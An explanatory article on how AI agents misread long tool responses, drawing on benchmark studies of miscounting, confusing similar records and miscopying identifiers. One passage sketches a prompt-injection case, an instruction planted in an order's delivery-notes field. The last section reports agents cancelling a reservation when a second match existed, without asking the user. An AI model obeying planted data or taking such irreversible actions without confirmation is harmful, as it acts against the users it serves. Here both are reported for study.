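# How AI agents misread long tool responses: wrong counts, wrong entities and wrong identifiers

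## How an agent reads a tool response, and the ways it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads what they return and decides what to do next. The tools are ordinary software, such as a customer database, a booking system or a simulator, and the text they return is called a tool response. These responses can be long. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) collected responses from travel, shopping and company-filing services. The average length for each service ranged from 24,000 to 74,000 characters.

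An agent can receive the data it needs from a tool and still misread it, taking from the response something that the response does not support. It can miscount the orders in a list, give one customer the address of another, swap two digits of an order number when passing it to the next tool, or quote a price that has since changed. These errors matter more for an agent than for a chatbot that only answers questions, because an agent goes on to cancel, book or pay based on what it read.

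### The loop

In an invented example, an employee of an online shop asks an agent to cancel the desk lamp order of M. Lopez in Leeds, and to report the refund and the number of orders still open. The agent has separate tools for listing orders, looking up one order and cancelling one.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model that runs the tools, assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the employee's request, and sends it to the model.
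2. The model writes a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the arguments for it. Here it asks for the list of orders.
3. The harness runs the tool and receives the list.
4. The harness adds the call and the response to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The model writes its next output from this longer prompt. If the output is another tool call, such as a cancellation with an order number in it, the harness goes back to step 3. If it is a message to the employee, the loop stops.

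*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes much the same cycle for the Claude models. Both explain that the model only writes a request, which other software carries out.

So the order number in the cancellation call is a string that the model writes out afresh after reading it further up in the prompt, not a link to a record in the shop's database. The basic loop has no step that compares the two strings. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, also relies on the model to copy identifiers. In the shopping-cart example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), one tool creates a basket and returns its ID, later calls need that ID as an argument, and "the model is responsible for carrying" it forward. The 2026 revision of the standard relies on this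 more than earlier versions did. It dropped the session number that used to travel unseen in the header of every request, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog recommends that servers instead give the model an explicit identifier to pass along. The blog says this pattern is often more powerful, since the model can combine identifiers from several tools. The pattern also gives the model more strings to copy. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, instead recommends that the code supply the order ID if the program already knows it, so that the model doesn't have to.

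The context is all the text the model can read when it writes its next output. It grows as the loop runs, because each new prompt contains the whole of the old one with something added at the end. The limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens (small units of text, explained below) that the model can process in one pass, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens for the company's current models. Tool responses count towards this limit. An order list that the agent fetched at the start stays in the context, along with the results of later calls, until the harness clears or summarises it.

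### From structured data to a run of text

Most responses of this sort come in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), which RFC Editor's *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* defines as a text format for structured data. A JSON object is a set of name/value pairs between braces, and an array is an ordered list between square brackets. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax* notes that the two can nest inside each other. This is how a tool sends a list of orders, each with its own details. Each order is a record, and each name/value pair in the record is a field.

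In the invented example, the list tool returns fifty records. Two of them are written out here, and dots stand for the rest:

```
{ "shown": 50, "total": 143,
  "orders": [
    { "order_no": "48213907", "customer": "M. Lopez", "city": "Leeds",
      "item": "desk lamp", "price": 64.00, "status": "open" },
    ...
    { "order_no": "48213970", "customer": "M. Lopez", "city": "Cardiff",
      "item": "desk lamp", "price": 89.00, "status": "open" },
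    ...
  ] }
```

The header shows that the response holds 50 of 143 orders. The two customers named M. Lopez are different people, and their order numbers are identical except that the last two digits are swapped. A little later the shop applies a discount, and when the agent looks up only order 48213907, the new response shows a price of 58.00.

A conventional program doesn't have these problems because it parses the text once and then keeps each record as a separate object in memory. Code that fetches the price of the first order can't return the price of a different order. The program can read the length of the list directly, and a loop over the list visits each record exactly once.

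The model instead receives the records as text in its prompt. OpenAI's guide says the result passed back should typically be a string, which the model will interpret as needed. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the documentation of a widely used library for running models, notes in its example that the returned content "is always a string". The Model Context Protocol has a separate place for structured data but recommends that the tool also send the same data as text. The harness then determines what reaches the model. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of the source code of 18 open-source agent projects, found 19 separate implementations. Ten pass on only the text copy, four turn the structured part into a JSON string and pass that on, and four pass on both, so the same data appears in the context twice. The last one also passes on both when both are present.

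Software then cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, such as a word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark, and replaces each with an integer that stands for its place in the model's vocabulary. An eight-digit order number usually takes up several tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the whole conversation becomes one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each message begins or ends. The braces and field names of the order list are ordinary tokens in that sequence. Models have been trained on a great deal of JSON and generally interpret a closing brace correctly. But the model has to infer the boundary between one order and the next from the text each time, whereas the program stores each order as a separate object in memory.

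### Attention

The operation that connects a token to others far away in the context is attention. When the model is about to write the order number in the cancellation call, it compares its current position with every earlier token and gives each of them a score, s, for how relevant it looks. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, which *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) writes as

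α_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_L))

where L is the number of tokens and α_i is the weight on token i. The weights sum to one. The model then takes an average of the information stored at all these tokens, each counted according to its weight, and passes the result on to the next stage of the computation.

Since the total is fixed, whatever weight one token gains the others lose. As a made-up example, if the right token scores 5 and a hundred irrelevant ones score 0, the right token gets about 60% of the weight. With a thousand irrelevant tokens, it gets 13%. With a hundred irrelevant tokens and a single rival that scores 4.5, such as a token from the other M. Lopez's order, the right token gets 44% and the rival gets 27%. The average then contains a good deal of the wrong order.

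Theory supports both parts of this arithmetic. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on every item must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) cites earlier work for the observation that similar items also compete for weight. A longer list makes this competition worse because the highest score among the wrong items is likely to rise as their number grows. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) builds a theorem on this effect, showing that the right item can lose to a wrong one even when it is present and its score has not dropped.

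This arithmetic doesn't give an error rate, because a model runs many attention operations in parallel and in successive layers, and training can teach it to put a wide gap between the right record and its neighbours. The formula also varies. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a version that adds a learned constant to the denominator, so that the weights on the tokens sum to less than one. The arithmetic does explain why two near-identical records are a hazard for a model but not for a database query.

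### Five misreadings

Five different things can go wrong in the order-list example, even though the tools work and the agent calls the right ones.

- Wrong count: 31 of the 50 records have the status "open", and the agent reports 29.
- Wrong entity: the agent reports that the customer in Leeds will get back 89.00, which is the price on the Cardiff customer's order. The value is real and belongs to somebody else.
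- Wrong identifier: the agent settles on the Leeds order, then writes 48213970 in the cancellation call.
- Stale value: the agent reports a refund of 64.00, from the first response, although the later one gives 58.00.
- Part taken for the whole: the agent counts the 31 open orders correctly and reports that the shop has 31 open orders. It never fetched the other 93 records.

The categories can be hard to tell apart. A call to cancel order 48213970 looks the same whether the agent mixed up the two customers or picked the right one and miscopied the digits. Only the agent's other output, such as a message that names Leeds, can show which happened. The two errors need different fixes, since a better way of telling customers apart does not prevent copying errors. Stale values also come in two forms. In the example, the agent overlooks a newer price that is already in its context. If the shop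 had applied the discount after the agent last looked at the order, the context would not show the change, and the agent would have to call the tool again to find out.

Three other kinds of failure can produce the same wrong cancellation without any misreading. The first is invention, where the agent supplies a value it never received, such as a tracking number for an order whose record has no such field. If the agent miscopies a real number as 48213097, which appears in no record, the error is a wrong identifier, even though it looks like invention. The second is a poor choice of tool, as when the agent refunds the order instead of cancelling it. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) treats picking a tool from a large catalogue and understanding a long response as separate problems, with separate tests. The third is an attack. A customer could type an instruction to cancel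 every open order into the delivery-notes field, and the agent might obey. It would have read the field accurately but mistaken data for an instruction, because both reach the model in the same sequence of tokens.

### Three kinds of question

How much of a tool response an agent has to read correctly depends on the question it needs to answer. *LongFuncEval* describes the task with a question Q, a list of records r₁ to rₙ, and the position p of the relevant record in the list. Kate and colleagues sort the questions into three kinds and illustrate each with a list of rental cars and a few lines of code that would answer the question.

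An extraction question asks for one value, such as the cleanliness rating of one vehicle. The code finds the record with that vehicle's ID and returns one field. A filtering question asks for every record that meets a condition, such as the IDs of all cars with free cancellation. The code checks the whole list and keeps the records that match. An aggregation question asks for a result computed over many records, such as a sum, an average or the lowest base price. To find the lowest base price, the code collects every base price in the list and takes the minimum.

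The employee's request in the order-list example contains all three. The agent has to filter the list by name, city and item to find the right record, extract its order number and price, and count the open orders, which is an aggregation. To extract a value, the agent finds the one place where it appears and copies it. To filter the list, the agent has to test every record, and if it skips one, nothing in the answer shows the omission. The agent has to work out the number of open orders itself, because "31" doesn't appear anywhere in the response.

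## How length, position and type of question affect accuracy

An agent that gives a wrong answer may have misread a response, called the wrong tool or lost track of the request. Kate and colleagues at IBM Research ran two studies that test only how well a model reads a response. In both, the model gets one tool response and one question about it, and doesn't have to choose a tool or take any action.

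### Longer responses

*LongFuncEval* uses real responses from Booking.com services for flights, hotel rooms, seat maps, rental cars and attractions. Kate and colleagues created 566 questions from handwritten templates and wrote short programs to compute the correct answers. They lengthened the responses by merging the results of several calls, as if the original search had used fewer filters. Each longer version begins with the full shorter one, so the record that holds the answer stays first as the response grows from 10,000 tokens to 80,000. Even the longest version fits within the models' 128,000-token limit.

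Most models became less accurate as the response grew, with relative drops ranging from 7% (GPT-4o) to 91% (Mistral Large). GPT-4o fell from 69% of questions right to 64%, and Mistral Large fell from 72% to 6%. Accuracy on short responses poorly predicted accuracy on longer ones. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large both beat GPT-4o at their best but ended far behind it.

This design doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of distance, because the question comes after the response in the prompt and every added record also pushes the answer further from the question. In a second experiment, Kate and colleagues kept the response at 80,000 tokens and moved the answer record from first place to eighth. The table gives the lowest and highest share of correct answers in each experiment for four of the models.

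| Model | Length varies, record in first place | Position varies, 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64–69% | 61–65% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 39–57% | 35–47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35–74% | 35–43% |
| Mistral Large | 6–72% | 6–26% |

Every model was more accurate when the record came eighth than when it came first. Kate and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, a tendency to make better use of recent text. Position explains only part of the loss of accuracy, because Mistral Large scored at most 26% at 80,000 tokens wherever the record was, compared with 72% on short responses.

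Moving a record later in the response can also lower accuracy. GPT-4o scored at least 64% with the record in first place and higher with it in eighth, so its lowest score, 61%, must have come from a position in between. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test on long documents, found that accuracy on questions about words and paragraphs was highest at the start and end of the text and lowest in the middle. But when the task was to restore a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle. Developers who put the most likely record last therefore can't count on the same benefit with every model and task.

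### How much of the response a question needs

Two questions about the same long context can require very different amounts of reading. For *AgentLongBench*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated logs of an agent playing a guessing game, in which it searches a database with a tool, guesses a hidden item and gets feedback. They asked models about either the tool responses or the feedback, and calculated how many tokens a model must go through to collect the evidence for each question.

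GPT-4.1 answered questions about two sets of logs, each log 128,000 tokens long. In the first set, the tool returned long, unfiltered lists. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 68.2% of the questions about feedback, which needed about 540 tokens of evidence, and 25.3% of the questions about tool responses, which needed about 11,400. In the second set, the tool returned only the items that matched every condition, so the logs took many more rounds to reach the same length. GPT-4.1 scored 47.3% on feedback (about 2,000 tokens of evidence) and 36.0% on tool responses (about 3,000). Across the four groups of questions, accuracy fell as the evidence got longer, although the total log length stayed the same. These are only four averages over different sets of questions, so they don't prove that the amount of evidence is the cause, but they fit what Kate and colleagues found when they compared extraction,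 filtering and aggregation.

Their second study, *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, has 1,298 questions about tool responses from six real services: 580 extraction, 394 filtering and 324 aggregation. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the 15 models at reading a response directly, got 95% of the extraction questions right, 42% of the filtering questions and 60% of the aggregation questions. GPT-4o got 91%, 44% and 46%.

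Those scores leave out the longest responses, because Kate and colleagues removed any that were too long for the models. About 20% of the responses they collected would not fit in a context window of 65,000 tokens, and about 5% would not fit in one of 128,000. The longest company-filings response ran to almost five million characters. A working agent would still receive such long responses, in whole or in part.

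### How to score an answer

An answer can be wrong because the model misread the tool response, or because it wrote the right value in the wrong form. Kate and colleagues scored every answer in three ways, and the results differ greatly depending on the scoring method.

Exact match compares the model's answer with the correct one and ignores only differences in capitals, spacing, rounding, duplicates and the order of a list. It overstates misreading because extra text can make a correct answer count as wrong. If a question asks for a price without the currency and the model adds "USD", the answer is marked wrong even if the price is right. Some models added much more. On about 500 questions whose correct answers averaged six characters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote 1,044 characters on average. In one case it found the right number of available rooms, 20, then explained how it had searched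 the list.

The second measure, called "contains", also accepts an answer if the correct value appears anywhere in it. This gives credit to wordy answers that include the correct value, but a model that mentions several values can be marked correct by chance.

For the third, another model acts as judge. Llama 3.3 70B received the correct answer and the model's answer, without the question or the tool response, and judged whether they matched, allowing for paraphrase. Kate and colleagues warn that this judge often accepts wrong answers, so it understates errors. It could easily overlook one hotel missing from a list of twelve, or two swapped digits in an order number. Even with this lenient judge, every model scored well below 90% overall.

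The right measure of accuracy depends on how the answer will be used. A person can ignore a stray "USD", but a tool that expects a bare number may reject the answer. Swapped digits are dangerous because the next tool may well accept them.

Some exact-match scores are also hard to believe as measures of reading. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, got 0% on filtering and 58% on aggregation when it read the responses directly. Given the aggregation score, the 0% probably reflects a problem with the form of its answers. The limit of 1,000 output tokens may have contributed, because it leaves little room for a model that reasons before it answers. Llama 3.1 8B had a milder formatting problem in *LongFuncEval*. It did not follow the general decline in accuracy with length, because on shorter responses it wrapped its answers in unrequested JSON.

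### Reading directly or writing code

Kate and colleagues compared two ways of getting an answer from a response. In the first, the model reads the JSON and writes the answer. In the second, it sees the same JSON but writes a Python function, which a computer runs on the response. They also tried adding a schema, which lists the response's fields and the type of value in each. The table shows exact-match accuracy for four of the 15 models.

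| Model | Method | Extraction | Filtering | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Direct | 94.8% | 41.9% | 59.6% |
| | Code | 65.3% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| | Code and schema | 78.8% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 91.4% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| | Code | 72.6% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| | Code and schema | 79.7% | 60.7% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 87.2% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| | Code | 84.8% | 60.9% | 79.3% |
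| | Code and schema | 76.7% | 74.6% | 84.9% |
| GPT-oss-120b | Direct | 30.9% | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| | Code | 78.3% | 60.4% | 88.6% |
| | Code and schema | 86.4% | 67.5% | 96.6% |

For extraction, direct reading beat code in 10 of the 15 models. The five exceptions include the four models that scored 3% or less on filtering by direct reading, and the form of those four models' answers may explain both results. For filtering and aggregation, code with a schema beat direct reading with a schema in all 15 models. Without the schema, code beat direct reading on both tasks in 13 models. Code goes through every record, but it can still test the wrong field.

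Kate and colleagues also compared how GPT-4o did on each question when it read the tool response directly and when it wrote code, with the schema in the prompt both times.

| Type of question | Right answer became wrong | Wrong answer became right | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 14% | 1% | 85% |
| Filtering | 8% | 26% | 66% |
| Aggregation | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| All | 9% | 18% | 73% |

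The switch fixes twice as many answers as it breaks, and about two-thirds of the broken answers are to extraction questions. The obvious remedy is to use direct reading for extraction questions and code for the rest. Based on the scores with a schema, perfect sorting would raise GPT-4o from 75% overall to about 80%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 74% to about 82%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because even DeepSeek-V3, the best of four models at telling the question types apart, was right only 80% of the time. Kate and colleagues add that they tested the sorting on only 50 question templates and that running two methods makes a system more complicated.

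When models answered by writing code, adding the schema raised the overall score of 14 of the 15 models and left the other unchanged. Claude 4 Sonnet gained about 12 points and Granite 3.3 8B about 13. When models read the response directly, the schema had a small and mixed effect on most of them, but Granite lost 14 points. Code was most accurate when the model saw the whole response, less accurate with a shortened version that kept one entry from each list, and least accurate with the schema alone. A schema may show that a price is a string, for example, without showing that every price begins with "USD", and a function that doesn't remove those letters will fail.

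The advantage of code over direct reading also shrank when Kate and colleagues told the models to reason step by step and scored the answers with the "contains" measure, which they used because reasoning makes answers longer. Direct reading beat code on aggregation for 10 of the 15 models and on filtering for 8, up from 5 and 6 without the reasoning prompt. Some of those wins may be luck, since a long chain of reasoning mentions many values and one may match the correct answer by chance. But current models commonly reason before they answer, so the large margins in the exact-match table may not carry over to them.

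Developers have nevertheless adopted the code method. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) offers it as a ready-made component that runs between the tool and the agent.

### What goes wrong, and what shorter responses would gain

To see what lay behind the scores, Kate and colleagues went through 50 failures of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B by hand. Most of them were of four types:

- Misread structure: the model takes the right kind of value from the wrong record. Asked for the area of one type of hotel room, it gives the area of another.
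- Ambiguous names: several fields mean nearly the same thing. The hotel-room responses have a "name", a "room_name" and a "name_without_policy", with different contents.
- Wrong format: the model returns a field name and its value, for example, when the question asked for the value alone.
- Failed code: the function assumes the wrong type of data or looks in the wrong part of the JSON.

Only the first two are misreadings in the sense used here, and the study doesn't report a count for each type, so its error rates don't show how often models misread responses. In one of its examples, the model misreads the structure of a response and gives a plausible but wrong answer. The response describes a journey from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki, and the question asks for the arrival airport of flight 1406. That flight is the first leg, so the answer is Helsinki. The model answered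 Stockholm, which is the arrival airport of the whole journey and appears earlier in the response under the same field name.

To test whether surrounding data causes such errors, Kate and colleagues gave some of the models responses cut down to the parts that the correct program needed. The average length fell from 60,968 characters to 5,056, and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points depending on the model, with gains for both direct reading and code. The gain is an upper limit, because the cutting relied on the correct program, which no working agent has in advance. The test also doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of similar fields, since cutting reduced both. Depth of nesting seems to matter less. Neither study found a clear link between accuracy and how many levels down the answer was.

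### What newer models have shown

These results come from models that are now old. Kate and colleagues presented the second study at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, but the version of GPT-4o they tested dates from November 2024. Nobody appears to have rerun either test on the leading models of late 2026, though other tests partly overlap with these two.

Looking up a single value is mostly solved. *LEAPS* (2026) reports that models available through commercial APIs have mostly saturated simple recall tests at 512,000 tokens, including one that asks for the value of a given key in a long JSON object. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models have also mostly saturated RULER, a standard long-context test, but not OOLONG, which asks for counts and other results computed over many entries.

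Models also do much better on lookups than on other questions when the JSON response is small. Nandakishore (2026), in *JTON*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, seven sets of 20 to 25 records each. With the data in JSON, the models together got 95.7% of lookups right, 52.9% of filtering questions, 51.4% of counts and 47.1% of sums and averages. Some of the ten are small or old, which lowers the averages, but even the best, GPT-5.1-codex, got only 26 of its 35 questions right. If all seven of its lookups were correct, it got 19 of the other 28 right. One answer changes a model's score by almost three percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. The gap between lookups and the other types is based on 70 answers per type and is too large to be chance. Length can't be the main reason for it, since no response was longer than about 3,700 tokens in compact form.

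Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, isolated the effect of the question. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models lists of random words about 128,000 tokens long. In one version the model had to find any run of words that met certain conditions, and in the other it had to find all such runs. Each list contained exactly one, so the correct answer was the same in both versions. Most models were much less accurate when asked for all runs, presumably because they had to rule out the rest of the list, but Opus was more accurate. Changing "any" to "all" turns an extraction task into a filtering task, though this test used word lists rather than tool responses.

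*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept 15 office-type tasks the same while increasing the amount of data behind the tools from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. The share of tasks completed fell from 96.0% to 14.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 72.0% to 21.3% for GPT-5.2. Misreading was only one of the causes. Agents also stopped searching too soon and forgot instructions, and Opus could hold only 200,000 tokens, so at the longest setting it lost the earlier part of its context. Some errors came after a correct reading, as when an agent found that a machine's vibration reading was 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

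In *When Agents Fail* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reran the 256,000-token tasks with newer models. GPT-5.5 completed 76.0% of them in OpenAI's Codex harness, far above the earlier 21.3%, but both the model and the harness had changed. In the same study, the open-weight model MiniMax M3 scored from 12.7% to 87.0% across four harnesses. Across the main set of models, average scores varied 2.6 times as much between harnesses as between models. Users of such agents benefit from the improvement, but it doesn't show how much better the models have become at reading a long response.

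One reason for the gap in the evidence is that researchers have stopped asking models to read large tables directly. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) still reports that GPT-5 scored 59% on OOLONG when it received the whole document, compared with 72% for a coding agent. But the documents averaged 629,000 tokens, so many were probably too long for the model to take in at once. *SleuthBench* (2026) tests much newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, on tables of 1,000 rows. It gives them a Python tool and keeps the table out of the prompt, on the grounds that language models are unreliable even at looking up a cell. It cites two studies for this claim, both from 2024.

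## Attributing data to the wrong entity

Current models usually find the right value when asked for only one. When they fail, they can return a real value from another record, such as the Cardiff customer's price for the Leeds order. This error is hard to spot because the price exists and comes from the right field.

To avoid this error, the model has to link each price to its order as it processes the text, which researchers call binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, traced how models use these links to find an item again. Their results suggest which records a model is likely to confuse.

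### Three ways of finding a linked item

The running example lists what four people love: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. A model asked what Tim loves could get to "tea" in more than one way.

The positional mechanism uses the order of the list. The model locates Tim in the fourth pair and retrieves the drink from the fourth pair. Earlier studies concluded that models retrieve items this way, but the best evidence came from lists of only two or three pairs.

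The lexical mechanism uses the name itself to retrieve whatever the model has linked to "Tim". Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and "Tim" comes before "tea", so the model can store the name along with the drink when it reaches "tea".

The same restriction prevents the model from using the lexical mechanism to answer "Who loves tea?" "Tim" comes before "tea", so the information stored at "Tim" can't include the drink. The model instead relies on what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the reflexive mechanism. While processing the list, the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it to the name.

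### The swap experiments

In an ordinary run, all the mechanisms produce the same answer, so the output doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished them by copying part of the model's internal state from one run to another. In the second run, they rearranged the pairs (Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea) and asked what Ann loves.

A model processes text in layers, and at every token each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed so far. The researchers copied these numbers from the last token of the second run, at the last layer before the model fetches its answer. They inserted them at the same place in the first run and let that run continue. The model was still using the first list of people, but the information about what to fetch now came from the second run, so each mechanism would lead to a different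 answer.

| Mechanism | What the copied numbers refer to | Predicted answer in the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |
| None (the copy has no effect) | – | tea |

The reflexive prediction needed a further check. "Pie" was also the correct answer in the second run, so the researchers might have copied a finished answer rather than a pointer. To test this, they changed Ann's food in the second run to cod, which doesn't appear in the first list. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied from the same layer as before, which fits a pointer to a word that isn't in the list, but it did answer "cod" when they copied from one layer later.

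The swaps were run on nine open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models did two of the ten tasks, and two of the smaller models did all ten. The tasks used lists of up to 20 groups of two or three items each. One task presented the groups as Python dictionaries, which look much like JSON.

With 20 groups, position alone largely determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the smallest Gemma model's answers, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. When an answer matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions, it usually came from a group close to the one the positional mechanism predicted, so the model's information about position was approximate.

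Longer lists contain more text as well as more groups, so the researchers padded shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as the 20-group list. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. But when the filler reached 10,000 tokens, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened.

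Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised all this in a formula that gives each group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select, and the three w values are weights fitted to the data. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is greatest when i_P is near the middle of the list. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. So the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of one group, while the positional mechanism raises the scores of i_P and its neighbours. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

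The formula's probabilities matched the model's with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's summary reports this as "95% agreement", which doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The earlier view, in which the model always picks exactly the group that the positional mechanism selects, scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). The bell curve without the other two mechanisms scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question asked for.

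The neighbouring answers appeared because the researchers had forced the mechanisms to disagree, so these figures are not error rates. When two of the mechanisms pointed to the same group, the smallest Gemma model consistently gave the right answer, and in one set of runs accuracy was 98% before the researchers interfered. The experiments show which clues a model combines and which of them is weak. A real error becomes more likely when the other clues are also poor.

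### From foods to customer records

Two records with the same name provide poor clues of this kind. The two M. Lopez orders share both the name and "desk lamp", so neither clue distinguishes them. Position can't reliably distinguish them either if they are somewhere in the middle of 50 records, which leaves only the city. Applying the swap experiments to these orders is an inference, because nobody has published such experiments on real tool responses or frontier models, and every name in the lists of Gur-Arieh and colleagues was different.

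The order of the fields may also matter. In the example, each record starts with the order number, name and city, and the price comes later. The model can therefore store the price together with "Leeds". But it has to get back to the order number from a later field, as it does from "tea" to "Tim". In the experiments, models could do both, and the results don't show that either direction produces more errors.

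Records in the same format may cause more errors than similar names do. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* includes a test in which the model had to find one record among 300 (about 20,000 tokens) and return its answer. When the other records had the same format but named different entities, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 88.9% of the time and GPT-4.1 96.7%. When the others shared a surname with the target, they scored 100% and 98.3%. With unrelated text, both scored 100%. Only Claude's drop from 100% to 88.9% was statistically significant. The people who shared a surname had different first names, so the test doesn't cover cases like two customers who are both "M. Lopez". Agents normally face the same-format condition, because a list tool returns every record in the same format.

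The same paper has a smaller test in which GPT-4o had to find one fact in a passage from a novel, among similarly worded sentences that gave other values. It made six errors in 40 trials, and every wrong answer was one of the other values in the passage.

Repeated field names cause a related difficulty. All 50 orders have a "price", so the field name identifies the kind of value to fetch but not the record to take it from. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) examined these two parts of a lookup separately. Three small models were given tables of 256 cells, written either row by row, with the column names only at the top, or column by column, with each name beside its values. The models had to find the row with a given value and return another value from the same row.

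The errors depended on the layout. On tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, written row by row, one Qwen model chose a value from the right row 69% of the time but from the right column only 4% of the time. On tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, written column by column, it chose the right column 77% of the time and the right row 7%. Chance explains some of this, since a random cell would be in the right one of four rows or columns 25% of the time. Still, the model usually found the row or column whose values were written together and usually missed the one it had to work out by counting positions.

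The column-by-column error matters most here because it gives one customer's price to another. Ordinary JSON should reduce both errors, because it keeps a record's values together and repeats the field name beside each one. This too is inference, as Ma and colleagues didn't test JSON. They did test the effect of scattering related data, by having one model search lists of labelled values for the value that two groups had in common. With 16 values per group, the model was right 33% of the time when each group was in one block and 11% when the groups were fully mixed. An agent faces a similar task when a customer's name is in one tool response and the customer's orders are in another, although models this small are a poor guide to how well a leading model would do.

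Agents can also confuse values within a single record when its fields are nested or have overlapping names, as with the two arrival airports in the Munich to Stockholm journey. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) found comparable errors with patient data in FHIR, a standard format for health records. A prescription may refer to a separate record for the drug's name, and agents failed to follow the reference. They also often filtered lab results by the readable description instead of the standard code, so what they found was wrong or incomplete. Misinterpreting the structure was a significant source of error even when the agent had retrieved all the right records.

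### How often agents choose the wrong entity

Models make the same kind of mistake with long documents about similar subjects. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a catalogue of errors in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, describes a model that wrongly combined facts about two defendants. The catalogue doesn't show how common this is, but two other studies have measured how often agents act on the wrong entity.

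*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus and Llama 3.3 70B, on 60 office tasks involving emails, meetings, documents, customer accounts and support tickets. Each model did each task with several methods. No model chose the wrong tool, but with the four methods that required the agent to act, the agent acted on the wrong entity in 24% to 26% of runs.

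That figure is a poor estimate of misreading. In some tasks the request fitted several entities equally well, so any action counted as wrong, but the agent wasn't allowed to ask which one was meant. In others the right target depended on dates or recency, and the simplest method failed every time, typically by rescheduling the wrong launch-related meeting. The published rates imply that these two groups account for 65 of that method's 78 wrong actions. Five different models failed every date task, so the wording of those tasks may be partly to blame. The wrong-action rate was 20% for tasks with colliding names, and zero for tasks with near-duplicate records, similarly named customer accounts or different versions of a document.

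In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agent ask the user questions. In their main experiment, a user requests something irreversible, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations fit the request, so the agent should ask which one the user means. The researchers varied what the search tool returned and recorded how often the agent went ahead without asking. They tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra).

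| What the search returns | Earlier models acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a total of 2 | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The row with the total of 2 is the most relevant to misreading. The response showed that a second reservation existed, but in 54% of runs the earlier models still cancelled the one they could see. Most of them could report the total correctly when the researchers asked about it separately, so they had the information and failed to use it. Their instructions stated only their role. Adding a line that limited them to what the user had authorised cut the rate of these cancellations to 9%, but it also made the models act less often when only one record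 matched.

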